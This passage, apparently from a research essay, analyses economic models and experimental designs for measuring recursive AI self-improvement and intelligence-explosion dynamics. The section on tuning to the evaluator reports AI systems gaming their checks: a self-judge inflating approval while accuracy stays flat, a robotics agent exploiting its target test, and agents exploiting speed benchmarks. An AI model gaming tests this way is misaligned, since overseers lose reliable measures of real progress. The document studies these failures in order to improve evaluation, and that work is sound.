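Cunningham's condition leaves out how long each cycle of improvement takes. Mikhail Burtsev includes this delay in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, where improvements amplify one another if χa/σ is greater than 1. The "recursive gain", a, is the amount by which better AI research capability raises later research productivity. χ is the fraction of that benefit that survives testing, training and deployment, and σ is the rate at which further progress gets harder. More money or staff speeds up progress without changing the threshold. The delay doesn't change the threshold either, but it limits how fast improvements can amplify one another. If the ratio is 1.5 and the delay is six months, the effect of an improvement can grow at most 1.5-fold every six months, however many researchers and processors the company has. Burtsev chose his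 values for illustration, since nobody has measured a, χ or σ separately. His recursive gain can be positive even when each successor needs more work than its producer for the next improvement, so Sunehag's test for recursive gain is closer to testing whether χa/σ exceeds 1.

The delay matters most for the extreme scenarios, in which capability approaches infinity in a finite time. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that such growth is impossible unless the time to complete each loop rapidly approaches zero. As long as each new model takes weeks or months to train and test, even a loop well above the threshold would produce slower growth than this.

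## Separate returns on AI efficiency and AI capability

The elasticity in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* combines all the ways a better model helps research into one number. A better model can take over tasks that only people could do before, or get more done on the tasks it already had. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, treats these effects separately and argues that a software intelligence explosion needs both. His estimates put one well above the required level and the other almost exactly at it.

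Tadepalli, of the research organisation GovAI, defines *capability* as the share of AI research tasks that AI can do at all, rather than as a performance level such as an ECI score. He defines *efficiency* as the research output that AI produces per unit of computation on those tasks. He treats quality and cost within a task as interchangeable, so if a model already writes training code and its successor writes better code for the same money, he counts this as a gain in efficiency, although most people would call the successor more capable.

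The closest counterparts to improvement efficiency in Tadepalli's paper are two *returns ratios*, one for AI efficiency and one for AI capability. Each divides progress in that quantity by the growth in research input. Efficiency and capability alone don't measure improvement efficiency. For example, a rise in efficiency as Tadepalli defines it means that AI labour has become cheaper, but doesn't show how much research that took.

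### The task model

Standard growth models measure all researchers in the same units, so enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible for AI research because it would mean that some number of first-year computer science students could outdo Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli therefore divides research into tasks, some of which AI cannot do no matter how many copies are running.

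A fixed number of people and a fixed stock of processors share the research. People can do every task, but AI can do only a share α of the tasks. The processors run AI models, which together do as much work as X human researchers. Tadepalli calls X *effective compute*, and it rises as the models become more efficient.

The tasks are complements, so fast progress on some of them is worth little if others lag behind. A parameter σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, sets how strongly this holds. At σ = 0 the slowest task determines the total, and Tadepalli uses 0.61. The company divides its people and processors among the tasks to get as much research done as possible. For a company with 100 researchers, his formula gives these totals, in researcher-equivalents:

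| Effective compute | AI can do 50% of tasks | AI can do 90% of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 200 |
| 1,000 | 428 | 1,099 |
| 10,000 | 546 | about 6,800 |
| Unlimited | 591 | about 37,000 |

In the left column, only efficiency improves. Half the tasks still depend on the same 100 people, so even unlimited AI labour cannot raise the total above 591. Economists call this a Baumol effect. In general, the maximum total is the number of researchers divided by (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ)).

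The top row shows capability improving alone. The processors do the work of 100 researchers whether AI can handle 50% of the tasks or 90%, so the total stays at 200. Spreading the processors over more tasks leaves less computation for each, and some people have to go back to tasks that AI could do.

### The law of motion

The research then improves the technology:

Ȧ = δ R^λ A^(1−β)

A is the level of AI technology, Ȧ is the speed at which it rises, R is research output and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1. When it is below 1, parallel teams partly duplicate each other's work, so doubling R less than doubles Ȧ. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

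When the level of technology A rises by 1%, efficiency rises by η% and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks by μ%. The smaller share raises the ceiling in the table by μ/(1−σ)%. In the long run, research output R follows either efficiency or the ceiling, whichever grows more slowly, so R grows like A^m, where m is the smaller of η and μ/(1−σ).

Dividing the law of motion by A gives the growth rate of the technology, which is proportional to A^(λm−β). It keeps rising only if λm is greater than β. Since m is the smaller of two numbers, both have to pass:

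λη/β > 1 and λμ/((1−σ)β) > 1

The left-hand sides are the efficiency returns and the capability returns. Efficiency returns are the number of times effective compute doubles when cumulative research doubles. Capability returns are the same measure for the ceiling that human-only tasks place on research.

A simpler example shows why 1 is the threshold. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson imagine one AI researcher that writes a paper a month. Two papers double the software's efficiency, so the same hardware can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If they take 2, 3 and 4.5 papers instead, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and progress keeps accelerating. Ideas get harder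 to find in both cases, but the returns are about 0.6 in the first and 1.7 in the second.

### Efficiency returns of 1.07

The technology level A has no natural unit, so nobody can measure η, μ or β on its own. Tadepalli gets round this by assuming that technology and research input both grew at steady rates in the past. The unknown parameters then cancel, and the efficiency returns become a ratio of two growth rates:

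efficiency growth / growth in research input = 0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07

The rates are logarithmic, so 0.92 means that efficiency multiplies by about 2.5 each year, and 0.86 means that research input multiplies by about 2.4. The 0.86 rate comes from staff numbers since late 2022, which grew at a rate of 0.85 at OpenAI and 0.88 across AI laboratories.

An explosion can occur even while improvement efficiency falls. At the return of 1.07, each doubling of efficiency takes about 1.9 times as much research as the one before, so the number of doublings per unit of research falls by nearly half each time. Progress can still accelerate because the AI workforce also doubles each time.

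The efficiency growth of 0.92 is a weighted average of four estimates. The last column below shows what the returns would be if Tadepalli had used each estimate alone.

| What became cheaper | Growth rate | Weight | Returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running open models at a fixed score on science questions | 1.17 | 1/2 | 1.36 |
| Training language models | 0.99 | 1/6 | 1.15 |
| Training image classifiers | 0.92 | 1/6 | 1.07 |
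| Training, counting only gains that do not depend on scale | 0.09 | 1/6 | 0.10 |

Only the first estimate concerns the cost of running models, which determines the supply of AI labour. It is based on the prices users pay for models anyone can download, adjusted for cheaper hardware. Tadepalli acknowledges that it covers few models and a short period, from April 2024 to November 2025. Its 90% confidence interval, from 1.54 to 6.75 times a year, is consistent with efficiency returns from 0.5 to 2.2. The best models inside AI companies may also have become cheaper to run at a different rate from open ones.

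The last estimate comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. According to Tadepalli, the study explains a 6,930-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but a factor of about 2,700 came from changes that help more at larger scale, and only a factor of 2.6 is independent of scale. A software intelligence explosion would have to happen without the hardware growth that made those larger scales possible, so this low estimate may deserve more than a sixth of the weight. However, it describes training, not the cost of running a finished model.

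### From time horizons to a share of tasks

Capability is harder to measure because no public list shows which AI research tasks AI can do. Anthropic's R&D Automation Index rates such tasks, but the company publishes only the totals. Tadepalli therefore sorts tasks by how long they take a skilled person. He assumes that a model can do every task up to its time horizon and none beyond it. Capability is then the share of all working hours spent on tasks shorter than the horizon.

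To calculate how fast this share grows, he estimates how working hours are spread over short and long tasks, using 96 tasks from METR's time-horizon tests that people have completed while timed. For tasks longer than four hours, he fits a Pareto distribution, in which every doubling of task length cuts the remaining share of hours by the same proportion. With his fitted index of 1.31, that proportion is 60%. If 30% of the work were still beyond AI, one doubling of the horizon would reduce that share to 12% and a second to about 5%.

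The capability returns are:

(1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93) / (0.39 × 0.86) ≈ 3.45

- 1.31 is the Pareto index.
- 0.46 is the part of the growth in time horizons that comes from better algorithms. The rest comes from more training computation, which an explosion with fixed hardware would lack. The figure comes from *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*.
- 1.93 is the yearly growth rate of METR's 50% time horizon, which has doubled every 131 days since 2023.
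- 0.39 is 1 − σ. Nobody has estimated σ for AI research, so Tadepalli borrows 0.61 from GATE, Epoch AI's model of automation and economic growth.
- 0.86 is the growth in research input, as before.

The rounded inputs give 3.47, and Tadepalli's unrounded inputs give 3.45. When cumulative research doubles, the share of work that only people can do shrinks by a factor of about 2.5. Because the tasks are complements, this raises the ceiling on research output about 11-fold. Output actually rises by that much only if effective compute keeps up.

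The capability returns may not exceed 1, because the Pareto index depends on just 15 tasks longer than four hours, the longest of which took 18.5 hours. METR considers time horizons above 16 hours unreliable, so the formula now has to cover task lengths with almost no data. Fitting the curve from one hour upwards instead gives an index of 0.52, which lowers the capability returns to about 1.4. If horizons also grew at their slower average rate since 2019, doubling every 196 days, the returns would be 0.92.

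Task length may also be the wrong way to divide the work. METR's tasks have a clear scope and automatic scoring, which much research lacks. The failures in Kirgis and colleagues' shadow evaluations were mostly failures of judgement, which may have little to do with how long a task takes. By Naam's reading, the time horizon on OpenAI's own research tasks barely changed over the first seven months of 2026, which is a more direct challenge. If horizons on real research were flat, the capability returns would be zero, although harder problems may have hidden an improvement.

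### How often both conditions hold

Tadepalli gives each of the six inputs a range of plausible values and draws from these ranges 200,000 times.

| Result | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Both returns above 1 | 49% |
| Only capability returns above 1 | 37% |
| Only efficiency returns above 1 | 7% |
| Neither above 1 | 7% |

The 49% is the share of draws from ranges that he chose to cover the published evidence, within a model that may be wrong, and he stresses that it is not the probability of an explosion. Either condition could fail, because the 95% interval for the efficiency returns runs from 0.45 to 2.52, and the one for the capability returns runs from 0.60 to 8.22.

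He is more confident about which of the two returns is lower. Efficiency returns are lower in 80% of draws, which makes efficiency the more likely bottleneck. This result does not depend on whether either figure exceeds 1. Both ratios also have the same denominator, growth in research input, so an error in it cannot change which is lower. The result still depends on the Pareto index and the borrowed value of σ.

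The growth rate of efficiency also matters most to whether an explosion occurs. Knowing it exactly would remove 45% of the variance in that outcome, while knowing all five other inputs would remove 24%. An explosion occurs in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

These shares depend on the width of the ranges, and the efficiency range is narrower than the spread of the four estimates it is based on. Its 95% interval runs from 0.42 to 2.02, so the simulation almost never draws a value near the lowest estimate, 0.09.

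Tadepalli concludes from the same asymmetry that a government could prevent an explosion by limiting efficiency gains without limiting capability. At his central estimate, it would have to lower efficiency returns by only about 6%. But the interval runs from 0.45 to 2.52, so the necessary reduction could be zero or more than half.

### Other estimates of the returns to software research

Several researchers had already estimated the efficiency returns, which they called *returns to software research*, mostly from the cost of training models. Tadepalli compares his result with their estimates, including those by Davidson and Tom Houlden, Ege Erdil and colleagues, and Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill.

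| Estimate | Central value | Range | Field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | mainly running language models |
| Eth and Davidson | – | 1–4 | several fields |
| Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | computer vision |
| Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | computer chess |
| Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | language models |
| Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | computer vision |

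Most of the central values are above 1, the threshold for an explosion. But the estimates are not independent, since several use the same figures for algorithmic progress, and they are sensitive to what counts as research input. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill get 1.89 when they measure research on language models by the number of papers published in that field. This measure misses ideas from elsewhere, such as residual connections, a design feature of language models that owes much to work on computer vision. When they use OpenAI's staff and computation instead, research input grows at a rate of 1.15 and software efficiency at 1.1, which gives returns of about 0.96, just below the threshold.

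The range from 1 to 4 involves a good deal of judgement. Eth and Davidson start from measured efficiency gains, with central estimates between 0.8 and 3.5 in five fields. They then raise the result to allow for better use of finished models and for new abilities not counted in efficiency figures, each of which they think could double it. They also give a range of 0.5 to 2 for the case in which hardware stops growing. This range is the fairer comparison for a software intelligence explosion, and its midpoint in proportional terms is 1.

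### Whether AI labour can make up for fixed hardware

Eth and Davidson lower their range because past researchers had more processors for experiments every year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* lists compute for training, experiments and running AI researchers as separate possible bottlenecks. Tadepalli's model includes only the compute for running AI researchers, and he names experiments as one of the biggest potential obstacles he leaves out.

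Ho and Whitfill estimate that computation makes up two thirds of AI companies' research costs. For a rough calculation, suppose therefore that a 1% increase in computation for experiments raises research output by 0.67%, and a 1% increase in labour raises it by 0.33%. Counting experiments among past inputs raises input growth from 0.86 to 1.15 and lowers Tadepalli's efficiency returns from 1.07 to 0.80. If the number of processors for experiments then stops growing, additional AI labour has only a third of its former effect, and the efficiency returns fall to 0.27. The capability returns fall from 3.45 to 0.86, so both conditions fail. Ho and Whitfill's own central estimates also drop below 1 when they make this correction.

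Better algorithms would offset part of the loss by reducing the computation each experiment needs. Forethought adds that AI researchers could learn more from small experiments, and notes that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computation. But if only experiments close to the size of the best models are informative, more efficient training may not help, because companies use the computation they save to train larger models, and the experiments have to grow with them.

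In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how well labour can replace computation in research. They looked at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed their mix of the two between 2014 and 2024 as computation became cheaper relative to staff. If a 1% rise in the price of labour relative to computation leads companies to use 2% more computation per employee, the elasticity of substitution is 2. If the elasticity is above 1, AI labour could make up for fixed hardware, and an intelligence explosion would depend on the returns to research. If it is below 1, hardware would eventually hold research back, and an explosion would require ideas to become easier to find as technology advances.

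Whitfill and Wu's estimate of the elasticity of substitution between research labour and computation depends on how they measure computation. When they count all research computation, the elasticity is 2.58, which means that labour and computation replace each other easily. When they count the number of experiments near the size of the best models, it is −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. The estimates differ because processors became much cheaper while the best models became much larger, so the price of an experiment near their size rose faster than wages.

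Neither number is strong evidence. Both come from only 27 observations, one per company per year, and the staff figures include people who do no research. When Whitfill and Wu calculate the price of computation differently, the first estimate drops from 2.58 to 0.89, below the threshold. The second estimate is weaker still, because they had no data on research computation and assumed that it was always a third of training computation, the ratio that the news outlet The Information had reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they acknowledge that the estimate "could be badly wrong" as a result.

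A bottleneck limits acceleration but can still allow a large one. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson considers an elasticity of about 0.83, just below the threshold. At that value, with fixed hardware, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers could speed up software progress by at most a factor of about 30. Progress can also be fast for a while when returns are too low to sustain acceleration. If software efficiency first doubles in a month and the returns are 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, but Forethought calculates that software would still improve about 30-fold in the first year.

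## How to design a study that separates the two

The economic models estimate the returns to research from years in which AI models, budgets and research problems all changed together. An experiment can change the producer and hold everything else fixed. The cases differ in how closely they do this.

| Case | Producers compared | Starting system | Budget | Evaluator | What the result concerns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
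| Huxley-Gödel Machine against the DGM | Search methods that people designed | Same | Same number of tests, different CPU-hours | Same | Efficiency of the search method |
| Hyperagents, improvement@50 | Initial and evolved meta agents, both frozen | Same | 50 attempts, unequal tokens possible | Same | Gain per attempt |
| RE-Bench | AI systems and human experts | Same | Same hours, at several lengths | Same | Level reached at each budget |
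| PostTrainBench | Different AI agents | Same | Same processor and time limit, different model costs | Same | Gain within ten hours |
| Anthropic's training-code task | Successive Claude models | Same | Not published | Same | Size of the gain |
| Anthropic's R&D Automation Index | One company at two dates | Changed | Changed | Ratings by Claude models | Degree of automation |
| METR's investigation at Anthropic | One company in two periods | Changed | Grew | Same index | Pace of progress |
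| The two economic models | None directly | A formula makes ideas harder to find | Labour and hardware fixed by assumption | Growth rates | Whether acceleration can sustain itself |

Improvement@50 and Anthropic's training-code task each compare earlier and later AI producers on a single starting system, so neither can show whether the later producer would keep its advantage on a much better starting system.

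### The crossed design

In a crossed design, every producer works on a copy of every starting system. Suppose an old producer and a new one each improve a system that scores 40 out of 100 and another that scores 60, with the same budget and evaluator. These are their gains, in invented numbers:

| | Start at 40 | Start at 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Old producer | 8 points | 4 points |
| New producer | 10 points | 6 points |

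The new producer gains two points more than the old one from either starting system. But if each producer improves only its own generation, the old one starts at 40 and gains 8, while the new one starts at 60 and gains 6. The new producer then looks two points worse, because its starting system is harder to improve, which lowers its gain by four points and outweighs its two-point advantage.

The apparent deficit also depends on the scale. Here are the same gains as a share of the errors that remained at the start:

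| | Start at 40 | Start at 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Old producer | 13% | 10% |
| New producer | 17% | 15% |

If each producer improves only its own generation, the comparison is now 13% against 15%, so the change of scale alone makes the new producer look better instead of worse. In the crossed design, the new producer wins on both scales, because producers that start from the same system can be ranked by their final scores. When scores are averaged over several runs, a change of scale can still reverse a very close result. The scale also affects the size of the new producer's lead, which is the same from both starts when measured in points but larger from the higher start when measured as a share of errors.

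Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) prove in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* that, in general, if the current state of a system fully determines which improver works on it, the results of ordinary runs are always compatible with the improver having no effect. More runs don't help, because they only repeat the same pairings of system state and improver. An experimenter has to apply an improver to a system it would not normally work on.

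Both producers need copies of the same system, because two systems with the same starting score can differ in how much they can be improved. In an example from Chen and colleagues, two systems both score zero, but any improver gains 0.1 from one and 0.8 from the other. This could easily happen in practice. The Hyperagents grader scored zero because of its output format, and another could score zero because its model cannot do the task.

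Chen and colleagues examined 90 studies, posted by 17 October 2026, that describe their own systems as recursive self-improvement. Of the 26 that claim a better improvement procedure, 23 report a related comparison, but only four compare an earlier and a later procedure from identical starting systems with the same budget.

Another seven studies let the improver change in one run and freeze it in another, as the first Hyperagents experiments did, so the two improvers soon work on different systems. Chen and colleagues also did not count the Hyperagents transfer experiment, because it transferred the task agent together with the meta agent. Zhang and colleagues separate the two agents in the ablation in their November revision.

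### Results from the same starting system

*MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) reports one of the four matched comparisons. Its original improver and a rewritten version each worked on a copy of the same system, with equal budgets and test data that neither could see. The rewritten improver added 7.2 points and the original added 4.9. This fills one column of the crossed table. Running the rewritten improver on the earlier version of the system would help show whether its advantage depends on the system it starts from.

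*Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* describes a similar test of a system called SpecRSI, in which the updated improver gained 6.9 points and the original gained 5.7. Chen and colleagues classify the test's budgets as only partly matched.

The advantage can also depend on the language model. STOP, a system from 2024, rewrites the program it uses to improve other programs. According to Chen and colleagues, the rewritten improver did better than the original with GPT-4 but not with GPT-3.5 or Mixtral.

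Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, found no clear difference. Their system, AIDE², rewrites the code of an AI research agent and grades each version by how well it improves other programs within a fixed dollar budget. A production agent that people had developed over two years proposed the rewrites. Srikanth and colleagues work for Weco AI, which built the production agent.

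Srikanth and colleagues then tested whether the best agent found in the first 50 steps was better at improving research agents than the production agent that had created it. They had each one improve the same starting agent in three new runs of 50 steps. The average final grades were 0.780 for the new agent and 0.782 for the production agent. The new agent got close to its final grade after about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the production agent, but the researchers call the result inconclusive because three runs each are too few.

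The direct test did not confirm that the new agent was better at producing further improvements, although its benchmark results would have suggested it. The new agent had done at least as well as the production agent on two outside benchmarks, one in machine-learning engineering and one in weather forecasting.

### Learning from matched comparisons

*Learning from Revision Consequences* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses same-start comparisons during training. Its agents build up a library of *task skills*, which are reusable procedures for tasks. An agent discovers and revises these skills by following a separate text, the *meta-skill*, which serves as the improvement procedure.

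When an agent proposes a change to the meta-skill, the HMED method restores the state in which the problem arose, including the skill library and the visible history. It runs the search from that state with the old meta-skill and then with the revised one. It repeats the comparison from a second state and adopts the revision if its average gain is higher. In one case, the revision gained 0.04 more than the old version from the first state and 0.04 less from the second, so HMED kept the old version. A comparison from the first state alone would have favoured the revision.

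Other methods judge a revision by the outcome of the search it led to, wherever that search started. Feng and colleagues checked whether this outcome agreed with the matched comparison on which version was better. On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based world, the two disagreed in 15 of the 33 cases with a clear result. On ScienceWorld, which has text-based science tasks, they disagreed in 18 of 24. The search outcome therefore seems to be a poor guide to what a revision does. The matched comparisons may be noisy too. In the one run the paper traces in detail, each search lasted at most two steps.

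In the final test, the researchers froze the meta-skill each method had produced and reset the task skills to the initial library. The agent then did one new round of skill discovery on tasks it had not trained on, and the researchers tested the resulting skills on a separate set of ALFWorld tasks. The table shows success rates with two language models.

| Method | What training could change | Qwen3-32B | DeepSeek-v4-Flash |
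|---|---|---|---|
| No skills | Nothing | 41.05% | 68.65% |
| Static skills | Nothing after the library was built | 43.28% | 70.15% |
| SkillEvolver | Task skills | 42.54% | 73.13% |
| MetaSkill-Evolve | Task skills and meta-skill | 49.25% | 76.12% |
| HMED | Task skills and meta-skill, using matched comparisons | 50.41% | 76.67% |

Both methods that could change the meta-skill beat SkillEvolver, by about 3 to 8 points. This is fairly good evidence that they learned something reusable about finding skills. HMED led MetaSkill-Evolve by only 1.16 and 0.55 points, and this lead is much less certain because the scores are averages of three runs without confidence intervals. In the main ALFWorld test, where the agents kept the skills from training, HMED led by 2.62 and 4.11 points, but some of that larger lead may have come from those skills.

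Matched comparisons also did not help much for choosing revisions. When HMED used them only to accept or reject changes, it scored 49.25% in the main ALFWorld test with Qwen3-32B, less than MetaSkill-Evolve's 51.49%. It reached 54.11% when the agent could also read records of earlier comparisons before proposing its next change.

The frozen test compares the final procedures of different methods, so it does not show how much HMED's meta-skill improved over its own earlier versions. HMED also runs four extra searches for every proposed revision, and a measure of efficiency would have to count them.

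### Inherited notes and tools

Feng and colleagues reset the task skills because a producer can carry useful results from earlier work into a new test. Sunehag calls stored information that reduces later work *work-reducing information*. It may be a general debugging tool, which is a legitimate part of a better producer, or a note containing half the solution to the test. Chen and colleagues rejected one comparison in which the systems seemed to start from the same point, because the later system had inherited parts of solutions to the new tasks.

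An experimenter can test the effect of the notes by running each producer with and without them. In the invented example, starting from 40, the old producer gained 8 points without the notes and the new one gained 10 with them. Suppose the old producer gains 9.5 with the new producer's notes, and the new producer gains 8.5 without them. The notes then account for 1.5 points of the two-point advantage, and other differences between the producers account for 0.5. Repeating the test on unrelated tasks would show whether the notes contain general methods or only answers to the original tasks.

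### Tuning to the evaluator

A producer may learn to satisfy the evaluator without making the system better. Chen and colleagues describe a study in which a model's own judge approved 72% of the model's answers at first and 94% later, while the share of correct answers stayed at 20%. In a robotics study, the agent learned to stop exactly at the edge of what its test counted as reaching the target. Its changes kept passing the tests, but in 123 rounds it never completed the real task.

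The usual remedy is a held-out test, which plays no part in choosing changes, settings or the final version. *VibeTraining-Bench* (2026), for example, gives agents a complete AI system to improve within a fixed budget and scores the result on hidden test cases. Among the 90 self-improvement studies, 60% report a held-out test. The true share may be lower, because an AI assistant did much of the classification, and the figure was 45% in a sample that people checked.

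New test questions don't help if the test grader makes the same mistakes as the training grader. Suppose the training grader scores long answers too highly, and this bias raises the improved system's score by 10 points. A test grader with half that bias will overstate the true gain by 5 points. Where possible, the final test should use a different kind of evidence, such as running the code or asking experts.

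Srikanth and colleagues did this for programs that speed up calculations on graphics chips. The agents optimised each program on an isolated speed test. The researchers then used the programs in training real models to see how much of the speed-up remained. By this check, the initial agent had exploited the speed test in 55% of cases and the final AIDE² agent in 32%.

### Choosing the best of many noisy runs

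Picking the highest of many noisy scores overstates the gain, as with improvement@k, and also leads a loop to accept changes that do nothing. Suppose a loop tests 99 modified agents, none of them truly better than the original, and accepts each one that scores higher than all the agents before it. Chen and colleagues calculate that it will accept 4.2 of them on average.

The main AIDE² run made 99 proposals and accepted seven. Two more runs accepted two and four, so the average across the three runs was 4.3. The calculation assumes independent errors, which is unrealistic, but it shows that the number of accepted changes is weak evidence of improvement. The four outside benchmarks are much better evidence, because AIDE² didn't use them to choose which agents to keep. The final agent beat the initial one on all four.

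Testing the winner again on new tasks removes most of the upward bias in its score. In another study that Chen and colleagues cite, researchers retested 23 of the best candidates, and 19 of them averaged lower in later tests than in their first.

Finding out whether the process would succeed again requires rerunning all of it, not just retesting one winner. Only 22% of the 90 studies evaluated two or more complete runs, and a comparison of producers may need many more. If the gain varies between runs with a standard deviation of 3 points and the new producer's true advantage is 2 points, an experimenter needs about 36 runs per producer to have an 80% chance of detecting that advantage at the 5% significance level.

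The crossed design needs no more runs in total. With 18 runs for each of the four combinations, every producer still has 36 runs, and the experimenter also learns how the starting system affects the gain. Measuring precisely whether one producer's advantage depends on the starting system would take more runs, about 71 per combination to detect a 2-point difference in the advantage between the two starts.

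### Human help and full costs

The robotics study also needed about two human repairs to the surrounding program for every change that its tests accepted. Counting the cost of such repairs can change which producer looks more efficient. Suppose the old producer gains 8 points for $5,000 of computation without help, while the new one gains 10 points for the same computation and 20 hours of repairs. At $80 an hour, the repairs bring the new producer's cost to $6,600. It then gains about 1.5 points per $1,000, compared with 1.6 for the old producer.

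Experimenters should log each intervention and how long it took, and count failed candidates, training data and the computation used by the evaluator. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* adds that they should identify any outer search or evaluation process that stays fixed, since that process may be producing part of the improvement.

The final AIDE² agent's prompts were about one-seventh as long as the initial agent's on one benchmark and about one-fiftieth as long on two others. Comparing the agents by number of steps would miss this difference. The dollar budgets in AIDE² cover both model calls and running the resulting code, so an agent that spends less per attempt can make more attempts.

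Experimenters can separately report the resources used to create the new producer. As with the transferred hyperagents, creating it may be worthwhile only if it is reused.

### Ceilings

Two producers can look equally good because the starting system has little room to improve. *AI4AI-Bench* (2026) gives the example of programs that already use all of their hardware's speed or memory bandwidth. Even an excellent engineer cannot make such a program faster by rearranging the same calculation.

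A ceiling may also explain the tie in the AIDE² test. The original run ended at a grade of 0.778, and the two producers later reached 0.780 and 0.782. If the tasks and the inexpensive model inside the research agents allow little more than that, a better improver could not finish with a much higher grade. It might still reach the same grade sooner, as the new agent perhaps did.

To check for a ceiling, an experimenter can give a strong producer a much larger budget and see whether it produces a larger improvement. Including a weaker starting system also helps, if its low score isn't due to a trivial fault such as the wrong output format.

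### Budgets at equal reliability

Near a ceiling, two producers with similar final scores may need very different amounts of work for the same gain. Sunehag's reliable work budget can show this difference, but how the producers rank may depend on the success rate required.

Suppose the old producer reaches the target within 100 processor-hours in six of ten runs and never reaches it in the other four. The new one reaches it within 150 processor-hours in nine of ten runs. If only half of runs must succeed, the old producer needs the smaller budget. If 90% of runs must succeed, the new producer needs 150 processor-hours, and no budget has been shown to be enough for the old one.

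The best report would show what share of runs reached the target within each budget, for every combination of producer and starting system.

### Experiments inside a company

An AI company can vary which teams, projects or starting systems receive a new model, even though it can't run the same year of research twice.

One option is *staggered access*. Suppose a company gives a new model to a random half of its research teams and to the other half three months later. During those months, the first group cuts the cost of training by 12% and the waiting group by 8%. Apart from chance, early access explains the 4-percentage-point difference. Changes that affect both groups equally, such as cheaper chips, cancel out. METR had no such comparison when it estimated how much of Anthropic's acceleration was due to AI.

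Staggered access shows how one model affects a team's pace of progress in the short term. It measures efficiency only if the company also records each team's working hours and computation. The comparison will overestimate the model's effect if teams with the new model take processors from the waiting teams, and underestimate it if the waiting teams copy the first group's discoveries. Fixed processor quotas can prevent the first problem, but preventing the second would mean restricting the exchange of results. The comparison ends once every team has the model, so it cannot measure effects that take a year to develop.

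A company can control budgets more closely by *randomising projects*. It could list 60 small research projects, assign each at random to the new model or its predecessor, and give every project the same staff hours and computation. Listing the projects before assigning them would keep researchers from holding back those they most want to do with the new model, as developers did in METR's second trial. Reviewers who don't know which model a project used could judge the results.

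This design measures how much more a typical project yields with the newer model at a fixed budget. It comes close to the randomised trial that *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calls for. Because the project list is fixed, it leaves out any benefit from choosing better projects. The gains may also overlap. Ten changes that each save 2% of training costs may save less together than their separate results suggest, so the company should also test them in combination.

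To compare producers over longer periods, a company can keep older models, along with their scaffolds and a copy of the training code from the same date. A year later, the company can have the old and new models each improve both the old code and the current code. This small version of the crossed design separates the change in the AI producer from the change in the code.

The old code is a weaker test because the new model may have seen the company's later improvements to it during training and could reproduce them. The current code is safer, provided that both models work on it before anyone publishes further improvements. A scaffold written for the new model may also handicap the old one. Running both models with the scaffold written for each would show how much this matters.

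Small training runs make such an experiment affordable, but a change that helps a small model may not help a large one, so the company could test a few of the best changes from each producer at full scale. An experiment without people also won't capture how well researchers have learned to work with the newer model. To include some of that effect, the company could give each model the same limited number of researcher-hours and assign researchers at random, so that the newer model doesn't get the more experienced ones.
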